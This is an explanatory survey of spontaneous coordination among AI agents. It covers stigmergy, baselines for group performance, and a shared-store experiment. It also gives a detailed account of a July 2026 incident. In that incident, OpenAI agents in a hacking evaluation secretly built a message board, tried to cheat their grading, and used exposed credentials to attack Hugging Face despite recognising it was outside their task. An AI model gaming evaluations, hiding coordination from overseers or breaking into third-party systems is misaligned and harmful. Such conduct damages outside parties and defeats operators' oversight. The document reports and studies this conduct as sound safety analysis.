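# Collective problem-solving and spontaneous coordination among AI agents

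## What collective problem-solving means, and when coordination is spontaneous

In collective problem-solving, several individuals work on a problem and affect one another's actions. Ant colonies do this when their scent trails lead foragers to food, and research teams do it when one member's result becomes another's starting point. Psychologists and biologists have studied collective problem-solving for more than a century. Computer scientists now also study it in groups of AI agents, mostly in systems whose designers assign the agents roles and tell them to work together. But in 2026, several reports described agents that worked together although nobody had asked them to. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the largest case, in which about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged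 over 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had made.

Such cases raise the questions of how closely groups of agents behave like groups of people, and whether agents solve more together than the same agents would separately. Both answers depend on definitions that researchers do not always share.

### Agents and societies of agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. At each step the model receives its instructions and a record of what it has done so far, and returns an action, such as running a command or writing a file. Ordinary software carries out the action, adds the result to the record, and starts the next step. The instructions and the record make up the agent's context. The agent can draw only on this context and what the model retained from training. Runs of the same model with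 separate contexts have no access to each other's work, so each run counts as one agent.

Every agent also has a budget, which may limit its steps, its tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) or some resource that the task makes scarce. Budgets vary widely. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) allowed each agent 20 steps. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) allowed 160 and limited how many measurements an agent could take. Some of the OpenAI agents ran for days. Reading and writing messages usually uses part of the budget, so an agent that consults others has less left for its own trials.

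Agents form a society, in the broad sense, when there are many of them and they can affect one another through messages or a shared environment. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) sets four stricter conditions: each agent pursues its own objective, common rules bind the agents, the agents make their own decisions, and the population is large and interacts over a long time. A coding team with a planner, an executor and a reviewer fails the first condition because all three roles serve one goal. Two or three agents negotiating a price fail the last. By this standard, no agent society exists yet. *Superminds Test* (2026) instead requires autonomy, scale, interactivity and observability. Moltbook, a social media platform for AI agents with over two million members, meets all four. Observability seems an odd requirement, since it describes what researchers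 can see rather than what the group is like.

The broad sense is more useful for studying mechanisms because agents can make contact, pass on findings and split up a job in groups of only four or five, the size used in many controlled experiments. However, it also includes groups that barely resemble a society. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) argues that a population of agents can reproduce the surface of a human society without its substance, and suggests that the difference may lie in whether the agents coordinate on a shared task with real consequences. This hypothesis is based on two incidents, and earlier studies did not vary this condition.

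### Communication, cooperation and coordination

Suppose two agents, A and B, are looking for a fault in a program of ten files, and each can read at most six. If A posts a note that file 3 is clean and B reads it, they have communicated. If A spends one of its six reads on a file that only B cares about, A has cooperated. If A reads files 1 to 5 while B reads files 6 to 10, they have coordinated, because each has fitted its actions to the other's. If each had picked six files at random, the chance that both missed a given file would have been 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and together they would have covered 8.4 files on average. By coordinating, they cover all ten with two reads left over.

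Any of these can occur without the others. A can post reports that B never opens. B can skip files that A has marked, without either agent sending a message. Biologists call coordination through such traces stigmergy, a term they first used to describe how termites build nests. Coordination can also occur without goodwill. In a race for a single prize, B still benefits from skipping files that it can see A has finished.

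The literature uses "coordination" inconsistently, so two studies that both report it may have counted quite different events. Abrahamsson and colleagues separate a weak sense, in which one agent acts on a trace that another left, from a strict sense, in which agents manage a dependency between their activities. An agent that opens another's file, finds it useless and carries on as before has coordinated at most in the weak sense. Eichhorn and colleagues use "cooperation" for exchanging information and "coordination" for organising joint work.

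None of these terms implies that the result is welcome. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together, from conflict, where agents with different goals fail to work together. They add collusion, which is cooperation where people do not want it, such as among rival sellers in a market.

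### Five degrees of spontaneity

Coordination is spontaneous when agents adjust their actions to one another without being told to. How spontaneous it is depends on how much the operator withholds. The operator may not ask the agents to cooperate, may not tell them that they have partners or a communication channel, or may not give them a channel at all.

1. The operator tells the agents to cooperate. In the AI Village, an experiment that Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, observed from outside, the agents have a shared goal and a group chat. Several of the experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also belong here, including one in which 45 agents had a common forum and instructions to review each other's findings.
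2. The operator tells the agents only that partners exist. Pricing games are a natural case, since a seller has to know that it has rivals, but nobody asks it to help them.
3. The operator tells the agents only that a channel exists. Eichhorn and colleagues did this in their main experiment, where agents fitting hidden mathematical functions learned of a message board and heard nothing about who else might be on it.
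4. The operator tells the agents nothing, but a shared medium is present. The agents of Abrahamsson and colleagues had a common store that the instructions presented as private scratch space.
5. The agents make the channel themselves, as on the July 2026 board.

Voluntary communication, meaning messages that the instructions do not ask for, can occur at every degree from 2 upward.

The borders between the degrees are not sharp. Announcing a "shared" message board reveals that someone else is there, so degree 3 overlaps with degree 2. Degree 4 covers some very different situations. In one version of their experiment, which had no board, Eichhorn and colleagues planted a note from a fictitious agent asking for data, in a folder that the instructions never mentioned. An agent that opened the note learned that another agent might be present and what that agent wanted, which is much more than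 a bare store reveals. In another experiment at degree 4, Anthropic set three agents to rewrite one program in three different languages on the same machine. Each was unaware of the others at first, and their contact began with a collision.

Results mean different things at different degrees. If agents cannot work together even when the operator tells them to, they probably lack the ability. If they stay silent at degree 4, they may not have noticed the other agents. Most of the older experiments are at degree 1, where success is weak evidence of what agents will do unasked.

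### Three yardsticks for a group

Psychologists who study group decisions often say that a group shows weak synergy if it does better than its average member, and strong synergy if it does better than its best member. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* uses both measures. *Decision Rules and Group Rationality* judges whether a group process is effective by comparing the group with a simple combination of what its members produce alone. The AI equivalent of that combination is the independent-agents baseline, which is what the same agents achieve with the same total budget when they work separately and their results are pooled afterwards.

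The choice of yardstick can reverse a verdict. Take five agents, each of which solves a certain problem with probability 0.3. The average member scores 30%. So does the best member, if one has to name it in advance, because the five are equally good. Now let them work apart. All five fail with probability 0.7^5 = 0.17, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − 0.7^5 = 0.83.

A group that discusses such problems and solves 60% of them doubles its average member's score of 30%, but five agents working independently would solve 83%. The group has to beat 83% for the interaction to count as a gain.

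The 83% figure rests on two assumptions. One is that somebody can recognise a correct solution, for instance by running a test. Where nobody can, the agents have to pool their answers some other way, and the baseline may fall sharply. If the five agents vote and at least three must be right, they succeed only 16% of the time, which is worse than one agent alone.

The other assumption is that the agents fail independently, but copies of one model may well fail on the same problems. In the extreme case, every copy solves the same 30% of problems and no others, so five separate agents together still score 30%. In a milder case, each agent has a 60% chance of solving each problem in the same half of the set and no chance of solving the rest. Each agent's average success rate is still 30%, but the pooled score is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4^5), or about 50%. Researchers therefore have to measure the baseline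 by running the agents separately, because they cannot compute it from an average success rate. If agents use messages to avoid repeating each other's failed attempts, their failures stop coinciding, and the group can in principle exceed 83%.

Biologists use the same method on animals. *Problem-solving in groups of common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus)* compared real groups of monkeys with "virtual groups", which combine the results of separate individuals. The real groups did better overall, but they reached their first solution no faster than the best individual in each virtual group.

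Another baseline is in use for AI. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose a collaboration gain

Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S,

where Φ_M is the performance of the group and Φ_S the best that a single agent can do with the group's entire budget. A value above 1 counts as a real gain from collaboration. This guards against the commonest error, which is to give a group five times the resources and credit teamwork for the improvement. It is not quite the independent-agents baseline, though. One agent with five budgets can learn from its early failures, while five agents with one budget each start afresh but can try five unrelated approaches. The two baselines coincide if the single agent merely restarts five times. Otherwise either may be the harder to beat, depending on the task.

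### Process loss

Process loss is the gap between what a group's members could achieve together and what the group actually achieves. If the five agents above persuade each other to adopt one mistaken approach and end at 60%, their process loss is at least 23 percentage points, because they could have reached 83% without communicating.

Human groups sometimes outperform their members because people know different things and catch one another's mistakes. Members may also learn from the discussion. *Cognitive synergy in groups and group-to-individual transfer of decision-making competencies* found that people in groups with strong synergy improved most in their own decision-making. But strong synergy is hard to achieve, and groups often struggle to beat even their average member. The French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann observed over a century ago that people pulling a rope each pull less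 hard as the team grows. Part of the loss comes from poor timing, and part from what psychologists call social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when one's own share hardly seems to matter. In discussions, a few people may do most of the talking. Performance also depends on the task. The weakest member limits the group when everyone must finish a part, but one person is enough to solve a puzzle with an obvious answer.

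### How agents differ from people

Theories of human groups assume members who are distinct, who remember each other and who will meet again. Agents often fit none of this.

Many AI agents are copies of the same model. Hammond and colleagues note that software is easy to duplicate, so one expensive training run can supply millions of instances. When these instances have similar contexts, they act alike to a degree rarely seen in people. When Anthropic started a swarm of agents at once on a game-building project, 18 of 30 chose the same name for their branch of the code. This similarity may help agents agree on a format or predict what a partner will do, but it also means that if one agent makes a bad decision, many others will probably make it too.

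Agents can share exact copies of files, although some files on the July 2026 board arrived corrupted or incomplete. A person who learns a technique from a colleague has to reconstruct it, with errors, while an agent can take a working program and run it without understanding how it works. An operator can even copy an agent in the middle of a task, along with its context. Anthropic points out that passing on context takes agents about as much effort as acting on it, so the long planning meetings of a human organisation may not be worthwhile for them.

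Runs are short, and an agent loses what it learned when its context ends unless it saved something to a file. In the experiments of Eichhorn and colleagues, each run was independent, so nothing could accumulate from one to the next as it does across human generations. Reputations rarely persist for the same reason. Unlike a person who cheats a colleague, most agents that cheat don't risk being remembered for it or losing later dealings.

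Finally, training may have taught some agents to work together before any experiment began. OpenAI trains its frontier models to delegate tasks to other agents and exchange information with them through an official tool, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The company also found rare cases in training where agents without that tool improvised their own channels, and where training then reinforced the habit. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the behaviour to generalisation from multi-agent training. This is OpenAI's interpretation of its own records, and it has not published a comparison with a model that lacked such training. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, observes that Anthropic's agents have also coordinated without permission, and thinks it likely, though unconfirmed, that Anthropic trains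 its models in a similar way. So even at degree 5, "spontaneous" describes only what the operator said during the run, and the agents may be doing what earlier training rewarded.

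## The message board that OpenAI's agents built in July 2026

The July 2026 message board is the largest documented case of spontaneous coordination among AI agents. It grew out of a security test in which OpenAI measured the hacking ability of several models using ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit a known software flaw. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and sandbox (an isolated virtual computer). Within a week, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

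Two accounts of the case appeared on August 26, 2026. OpenAI wrote one, and Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote the other with Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### Earlier boards

Agents were leaving each other messages before they built the July board. OpenAI traces the first message to May 12, when an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach. The agent left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking any agent that found the file to upload it. The next day, other agents began to find such notes and add their own.

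One internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board in late May. On June 27, staff following up a security alert linked it to ExploitGym agents using the package store as a board, and the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. Late on July 4, the agents' traffic brought the store down. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store on July 6, which erased every message, and resumed testing the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response to the outage did not realise that the board existed or what it meant.

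A new board appeared on July 8. The agents had no messages from the old one, but they did not start from nothing, because OpenAI had trained the main model behind the new board during the weeks the old one was in use.

### From one request to 1,200 agents

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the benchmark's target programs cannot be exploited through the flaw that the task specifies, which leaves those tasks with no proper solution. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Agents given such tasks rarely gave up and instead tried to cheat the evaluation. Most of what they later did together served that aim.

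One of these agents, which came to call itself PHASEONE10841, concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed other agents using the same package store, and at about 23:00 UTC on July 8 it posted a request for ideas where they could read it. Wijk and colleagues found that a different board had already been active for about five hours. PHASEONE10841 did not know about it, so agents in the same evaluation had started two boards independently on the same day. Far more agents used the second.

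Three hours after the request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. The pace fell from about 400 messages an hour in the first three hours to about 255 in the next three. OpenAI did not detect the activity until July 19, and the board grew much larger when the company launched more sets of agents on July 10 and 11. The total of 1,200 therefore depends partly on how many agents OpenAI started, and is a poor measure of how fast such a board spreads by itself.

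On the morning of July 9, PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent became one of the main coordinators. Soon dozens or hundreds of agents with different tasks were working on joint projects. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of these projects. PHASEONE10841 had asked whether anyone had access to a restricted dataset there, and on July 10 another agent posted login credentials that it had found exposed on the internet.

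Early on July 11 the same agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems. A second agent reproduced the finding and posted its version on the board, and hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join the attack. The share of agents on the board that took part rose from about 20% to over 90%, although some may have done so only briefly. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but went ahead anyway, while one judged it malicious and stayed out.

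At about 01:30 on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment. By early that morning, all eleven agents that the investigators ranked as the attack's chief coordinators had stopped. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed the runs, because they had not seen agents discuss many budgets running out together. The remaining agents carried on with less activity until Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. On July 20, OpenAI connected its own agents with the attack, and it disclosed this the next day.

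### Which agents took part

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, among other things. Wijk and colleagues attribute roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that ran with reduced safeguards in this test. Sol accounted for a somewhat larger share of the transcripts that the investigators obtained by searching for mentions of the board: 122 of 1,196, or about 10%.

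Neither account gives the number of agents started with each model, so we can't tell from these percentages which model was more inclined to communicate. Sol agents also used the board, so using one was not limited to a single experimental model. This doesn't show that Sol agents would start one, because OpenAI credits agents of the internal model with setting up the July board.

The difficulty of the task made a large difference. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the 198 that no model had ever solved. If the agents had discussed tasks at random, the figure would have been 22%. Put another way, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

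(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Participation also rose with the amount of reasoning that OpenAI allowed an agent. Agents that work longer may be more likely to run out of their own ideas or to come across the board by chance, but OpenAI's figures do not separate these explanations.

### What the agents sent one another

Questions and requests were very common on the first evening. As the days passed, agents increasingly posted findings and ideas. In the first hours, most messages were about valid solutions to the agents' own tasks, but by July 10 most were about the joint projects. Traffic peaked on July 11, when about 60% of messages and files related to Hugging Face.

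The table gives the mix for July 7 to 13, using the counts of Wijk and colleagues. It leaves out files.

| Type of message | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information, ideas and replies | 37,386 | 53% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results and offers | 6,716 | 10% |
| Coordination, such as plans and claims to a job | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automated logs | 3,115 | 4% |

Text patterns sorted the messages, mostly by the label at the start of each one. The top row therefore includes greetings, thanks and acknowledgements along with findings. The figure for coordination is probably too low, because agents sometimes handed out work in messages they had labelled as replies. The table supports the broad conclusion that agents answered and informed one another more often than they asked for things, but it gives little information about how useful the answers were.

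Agents also exchanged files, which they had to split into hundreds or thousands of pieces because each entry could hold only a short text. The investigators identified 5,855 files in the whole record and decoded 4,489; the other 23% were incomplete or damaged. Over the same few days, the agents developed conventions such as personal mailboxes, holds and vetoes.

### What the group achieved, and what it did not

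Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The best support for this comes from experiments that ended, or were likely to end, the run of the agent that carried them out. Some agents took that risk for the group's benefit, since others could read the result on the board even if the agent's own run ended. A larger budget would not have let a lone agent do this. Pooling everyone's results afterwards, as the independent-agents baseline does, would not have worked either, because the findings would have come too late for anyone to act on.

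The agents could also compare observations. Their virtual computers sometimes reset without warning, and one agent asked whether others had seen this happen. An early theory was that the computers were running short of memory, but many agents then reported resets that did not fit it. Another agent later built an automated log of the resets, which seems to have revealed a minor detail of how they worked. A single agent would have seen too few resets to test such theories. But the group also saw false patterns in the data. One agent wrongly predicted a wave of resets and persuaded others to hurry their plans.

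By July 13 the agents had not found the general method of cheating that most of the joint projects were meant to produce. OpenAI says the effort did not improve their evaluation scores. Much of it was unnecessary, because the agents were wrong about how OpenAI would grade them. Their work stopped suddenly on July 12, so it is unclear whether they would have got further with more time.

The two accounts differ on how much working together helped the agents. OpenAI writes that pooling work amplified the agents' capabilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". Wijk and colleagues are less sure, and find it hard to tell how much of the coordination "meaningfully helped their goals rather than distracting them". Their caution seems right, because neither account compares the group with agents working separately.

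It is hard to tell how much communication contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. Different agents found the first weakness and took the next major step, and each later discovery built on earlier ones, which suggests that communication mattered. However, over a thousand capable agents were at work, many for days, so some of the breakthroughs might have come from the number of attempts alone, with the board serving mainly to spread them. Separating the two effects would require running the same agents without a board, but OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the internal model. A simple comparison with the many agents in the same evaluation that never used the board would mislead, because the agents that did use it tended to have harder tasks and more room to reason.

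### How good the evidence is

The investigators had the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, which record what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote down as it worked. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits.

The extra visits gave the investigators more complete evidence. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test this selection, they drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of the 15 messages that concerned the attack, and a more thorough search by OpenAI traced six. For the third visit, OpenAI provided the 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the board. The investigators repeated the test with a new sample of 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them and the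 likely author of six more. They also confirmed that a name on the board usually belonged to a single agent. The record of the main board therefore seems close to complete, but it contains almost nothing about agents that never encountered the board.

The interpretation of that record is less reliable. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Those agents wrote over a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and the investigators worry that the analysis exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the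 activity was. This bias would make the group look more capable, so the claims about what it achieved deserve more doubt than the counts of agents and messages. The investigators also ran automated searches for joint projects and team structures, but did not have time to read much of the results.

The transcripts did not record when individual actions happened, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had looked up the time. In about 139,000 checks against known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but a few estimates were off by hours. The broad order of events is reliable, but conclusions about which of two agents had an idea first may not be.

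OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions for the investigation, and it could remove non-public information from the published text. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and the investigators paraphrased others. They state that, except where they note otherwise, the redactions hid nothing important to their conclusions. However, the published text gives few details of the agents' budgets, which makes it much harder to measure what the group gained by communicating, because the independent-agents baseline depends on the total budget. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They acknowledge that in some judgement calls they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators.

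OpenAI's own report covers a longer period, and the company could examine training records that the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, never saw. OpenAI drew partly on their work, so agreement between the two accounts is not fully independent confirmation. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

Some of the disagreements are small. OpenAI dates the first entry on the new board to 16:01 on July 8, while Wijk and colleagues date the main board to about 23:00. Both may be right, because PHASEONE10841 had been making test entries for about seven hours before it used them to ask for help. OpenAI counts 14 working Hugging Face credentials in the post of July 10, but the investigators count two.

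The accounts also differ on why agents joined the attack. OpenAI emphasises the search for ready-made solutions. Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that about 60% mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation worked, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. The accounts differ most on whether the collective succeeded. OpenAI's technical report states that it "successfully completed its objectives". That may fairly describe the break-in, but the agents' larger aim was to get better scores, and by OpenAI's own account they did not.

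A single case cannot show how often agents behave this way. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) analyses this incident alongside others from the same summer and points out that the record contains only rule-breaking that somebody noticed and disclosed. It omits groups of agents that stayed apart and groups whose boards nobody discovered.

Controlled reproductions can fill part of this gap. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), listing a shared message board in one line of the configuration was enough for agents to start coordinating on it. None of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, so no keys were shared. Because the configuration told agents about the board, this result concerns their willingness to use a channel, not their ability to create one.

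Another reproduction, *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), bears on OpenAI's view that training for teamwork encouraged the behaviour. Agents asked others for help much more often when their instructions said they had been trained to collaborate effectively. The paper treats this as possible but crude evidence about training. It may be weaker than that, because telling an agent that it is a good collaborator is close to asking it to collaborate, and the agents on the July board had no such prompt.

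## How agents discover each other through shared storage

The agent whose request drew the crowd to the July 2026 board had noticed signs of other agents in a package store they all used. Agents that run side by side often share caches, folders or memory services, which their operators seldom think of as ways to communicate. Contact through shared storage is a form of stigmergy, the coordination through traces that the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé named in 1959.

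### From termite nests to data stores

Grassé wanted to explain how the work of a social insect colony looks well coordinated when each insect seems to pursue its own business. Theraulaz and Bonabeau, in *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, describe the two explanations biologists had at the time. Some treated the colony as an organism with laws of its own. Others thought that each insect worked as if it were alone, and that the coordination existed only in the observer's mind.

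Grassé found a third answer by watching termites rebuild a nest. The termites influence one another only through the heaps of soil they build. Workers carry pellets of soil that contain a pheromone, a chemical whose smell affects other termites. At first they drop the pellets at random. Once a heap reaches a critical size, its smell attracts termites that add more pellets, which makes the smell stronger, and the heap grows into a pillar. If there are too few termites, the smell fades before the next one passes and no pillar forms.

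Builders can respond to shape as well as smell. Paper wasps are about ten times as likely to add a cell to their comb at a spot with three existing walls as at one with two, so they tend to finish one row before starting another.

One species of solitary wasp builds a mud funnel over its nest in five stages, and the look of each finished stage prompts the next. When a researcher made a hole in a partly built funnel, the wasp built a second funnel on top of the first, because it was responding to the state of the work and not to a memory of what it had done. Theraulaz and Bonabeau point out that if a wasp cannot tell its own work from another's, two wasps can in principle complete one nest without either recognising a partner.

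In *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I*, Heylighen (2016) defines stigmergy broadly enough to cover both people and software. Work leaves a trace in the environment, and the trace stimulates further work by the same agent or others. His favourite human example is Wikipedia, where a reader who sees a mistake corrects it without consulting whoever made it. Computer scientists have used the idea for decades. In the programming system Linda, for example, independent programs work together by putting data into a common store and taking it out.

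An agent has to use a step to look in a data store, whereas a termite passing a heap smells its scent automatically. For two agents to make contact through a store, one must therefore write an entry, and the other must later look in the store, read the entry, and act on it. If any of these steps fails, the store does not connect them.

### Four agents and one store

Abrahamsson and colleagues tested whether language-model agents complete these steps when nobody tells them that the store is shared. Each trial had four agents and one store. The instructions described the store as "a persistent key/value store attached to this workspace", where an agent could keep intermediate results. At each step an agent could list the entries, read one, write one, or submit its final answer. The list showed only the entries' names, and the entries did not show who had written them. The instructions also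 told each agent to keep working through obstacles and to "check your workspace again before submitting".

Two of the four agents had problems they could solve alone. The other two each had half of a calculation and needed their partner's half to finish. In the example that Abrahamsson and colleagues publish, agents 1 and 3 each had to find the eighth term of a number sequence. Agent 0 had to add up the digits of 861298 to get C_B, and agent 2 had to add up the digits of 659838 to get C_A. Agents 0 and 2 both had to report C_A times C_B. All four agents ran OpenAI's gpt-6-astra.

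1. All four agents listed the store and found it empty.
2. Each saved its own result. Agent 0 wrote 34 under the name C_B, and agent 2 wrote 39 under C_A. Agent 1 wrote 52 under "eighth_term". Agent 3 chose the same name for its own answer, 77, and so overwrote the 52.
3. Agents 0 and 2 listed the store again and saw three names.
4. Agent 0 read C_A and agent 2 read C_B, so each now had both halves.
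5. Both listed the store once more and then submitted 34 × 39 = 1326, the correct answer.

The trial took less than three minutes. Agent 0 had not set out to find a partner. When it saved its half, it noted that C_A "has not been supplied" and that it would store what it knew.

To check that the shared store made this possible, Abrahamsson and colleagues gave each agent a private store but kept the instructions and commands the same. Both partners gave the correct answer in 49 of 50 trials with a shared store and in none with private stores. A second laboratory got 47 of 50 and 0 of 50. The agents with private stores saved their halves just as often and used the store more, because they kept looking for a value that could not arrive. In the main study, the partners also failed in all 1,214 usable trials in which no agent read another's entry.

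### Looking twice

When Abrahamsson and colleagues removed the instruction to check the workspace again, the number of trials in which any gpt-6-astra agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50 in both laboratories.

Timing explains most of this. Every agent with half a calculation checked the store at the start, when it was empty, and its partner typically wrote the other half one step later, so an agent that checked only once was too early. With the instruction, 99 of 100 such agents in one laboratory and 97 of 100 in the other checked again after the partner had written, and all of them read the entry. Without the instruction, none did. Removing it also made the agents write less. At least one partner saved its half in all 50 trials for each laboratory with the instruction, but in only 28 and 23 without it.

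The sentence does not mention other agents, so the coordination still belongs at degree 4 of spontaneity, but the operator's wording clearly helped cause it. To predict whether agents will find each other, one has to consider routine instructions about tidiness and checking as well as instructions about teamwork.

The effect was less consistent in other models. In the first laboratory, gpt-5.4-mini read another agent's entry in 33 of 50 trials with the sentence and 11 of 50 without it. Removing the sentence made no clear difference in the second laboratory, where many trials were lost to technical faults. Claude Sonnet 5 rarely read another agent's entry, whether or not the sentence was included.

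### Which models made contact

The main study compared nine models from three companies, and every model was instructed to check again. The table gives the first laboratory's results. The number of trials varies because some trials were unusable and the laboratory ran two models for longer.

| Model | Trials | A partner saved a result | An agent read another's entry | Both partners correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
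| gpt-6-astra | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| gpt-5.4 | 50 | 48 | 50 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| gpt-5-nano | 49 | 49 | 45 | 15 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 49 | 34 | 26 | 12 |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 96 | 30 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| gemini-3.1-pro-preview | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| gemini-3.7-flash | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More capable models were not more likely to make contact. OpenAI's smallest model made contact in 45 of 49 trials, while Google's Pro model never did. The models differed mainly in whether they wrote anything down. If an agent works out its half but keeps the result in its own context, its partner can't find it.

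Agents were much more alike in how readily they read each other's entries. Across both laboratories, an agent saw another's entry in a listing in 501 usable trials, and in 493 of those (98%) an agent read another's entry. A trial counted if any of the four agents did so, so this rate overstates how reliably each individual agent responded.

Abrahamsson and colleagues found further support for this conclusion when they put both halves into the store before the agents started. The partners running gemini-3.7-flash, which had never saved anything in 100 trials, now succeeded in all 50 trials, and those running Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 48 of 50. A model that seems to ignore other agents may therefore never have encountered anything they left in storage.

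In gpt-5-nano's trials, an agent nearly always read another agent's entry, but both partners gave the right answer less than a third of the time. The count of reads includes irrelevant ones, and to succeed, each partner had to get the half it lacked and use it correctly.

The task made contact easier than it would usually be. Each agent's task text named both C_A and C_B, so partners already shared a label for what they were looking for. In the first laboratory, 396 of the 615 reads of another agent's entry used a name from the task. All the agents in a trial were also copies of one model, which makes them likely to choose the same names, as happened with the two "eighth_term" entries. The experiment did not test groups that mixed different models.

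### A second laboratory

The second laboratory was a colleague in the same research group, who rebuilt the experiment from a written description without seeing the original code. Both sides recorded digital fingerprints of their data before exchanging results, so that any later change could be detected.

With the original wording, most results matched. An agent read another agent's entry in 50 of 50 trials with gpt-6-astra, 50 of 50 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4 of 50 with Claude Sonnet 5. The rate for gpt-5.4-mini was lower, at 7 of 28 compared with 26 of 49. The colleague could not estimate a rate for gpt-5.4, because the software rejected so many of its replies that 49 of 50 trials were unusable.

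Contact was rarer with the colleague's own wording. Even gpt-6-astra read another's entry in only 41 trials, and both partners succeeded in only 13. Some of the decline in other models came from the software. Claude Haiku 4.5 disappeared from the results because it often wrote a sentence before its command, and the program accepted only the command. An input rule like this can make a model look as if it never communicates. The models' reasoning settings also differed, so the size of the wording's effect remains unknown.

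One weakness of the replication is that the original study's author ran most of the first laboratory's main trials after seeing some early results from the second. This problem does not affect the comparisons of shared with private stores, or of instructions with and without the second check, because both sides fixed the design of those comparisons before running them.

### What the agents knew about one another

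An agent can read what another agent wrote without knowing that the other agent exists, and some of the reads were accidents. In the trials with the colleague's wording, gpt-5-nano appeared to coordinate in 17 of 50, although none of its agents ever listed the store. Most had saved a note under a general name such as "calc" or "temp", gone back for it, and found a number that another agent had since written over it. Such accidents account for 61 of the 76 reads in those trials, and the partners never succeeded. Counting only reads of entries that the reader had not itself written reduces the 17 trials to 2. The same correction removes none of the first laboratory's positive trials, so accidents do not explain the main result.

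Agent 1 in the worked example had a similar accident. It had saved 52 and read back 77, which was good evidence that something else was writing to the store. But it only noted that "the cached 77 is incorrect" and submitted 52.

Abrahamsson and colleagues use a distinction that Lowe and colleagues drew in 2019 for agents that learn to communicate. Positive signalling means that a message carries information about its sender, while positive listening means that a message changes what its receiver does. The trials with private stores and those with halves already in the store show positive listening, since the partners succeeded only when the missing half was there to read.

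It is much less certain whether any agent wrote in order to be read. Agents running gpt-6-astra saved their halves in all 50 trials whether the store was shared or private, and the rates were also nearly equal without the instruction to check again. Abrahamsson and colleagues think this counts against deliberate signalling, but the evidence is weak because the agents could not tell which kind of store they had. An agent that hoped to be read would also have written equally often in both.

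Of 381 partners that read another agent's entry in the first laboratory's main study, only 21 mentioned another worker, agent or process in their recorded reasoning, and none of the 100 running gpt-6-astra did. Twenty of the 21 mentions came before the agent had seen any entry by another agent, so they were probably guesses from the wording of the task. The agents ran on a low reasoning setting and may have inferred more than they wrote. Still, they seem to have treated the store as a place to look up a missing value.

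In this they resemble a wasp that continues another's nest, although an agent has more information. Its context lists everything it has done, so agent 0 could tell that it had never written C_A. It might have concluded that a partner existed, or that the value was left over from earlier work, since the instructions called the store persistent. The task did not require it to decide which. The four agents shared results, but there is little sign that they discovered one another.

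### Unprompted contact outside the laboratory

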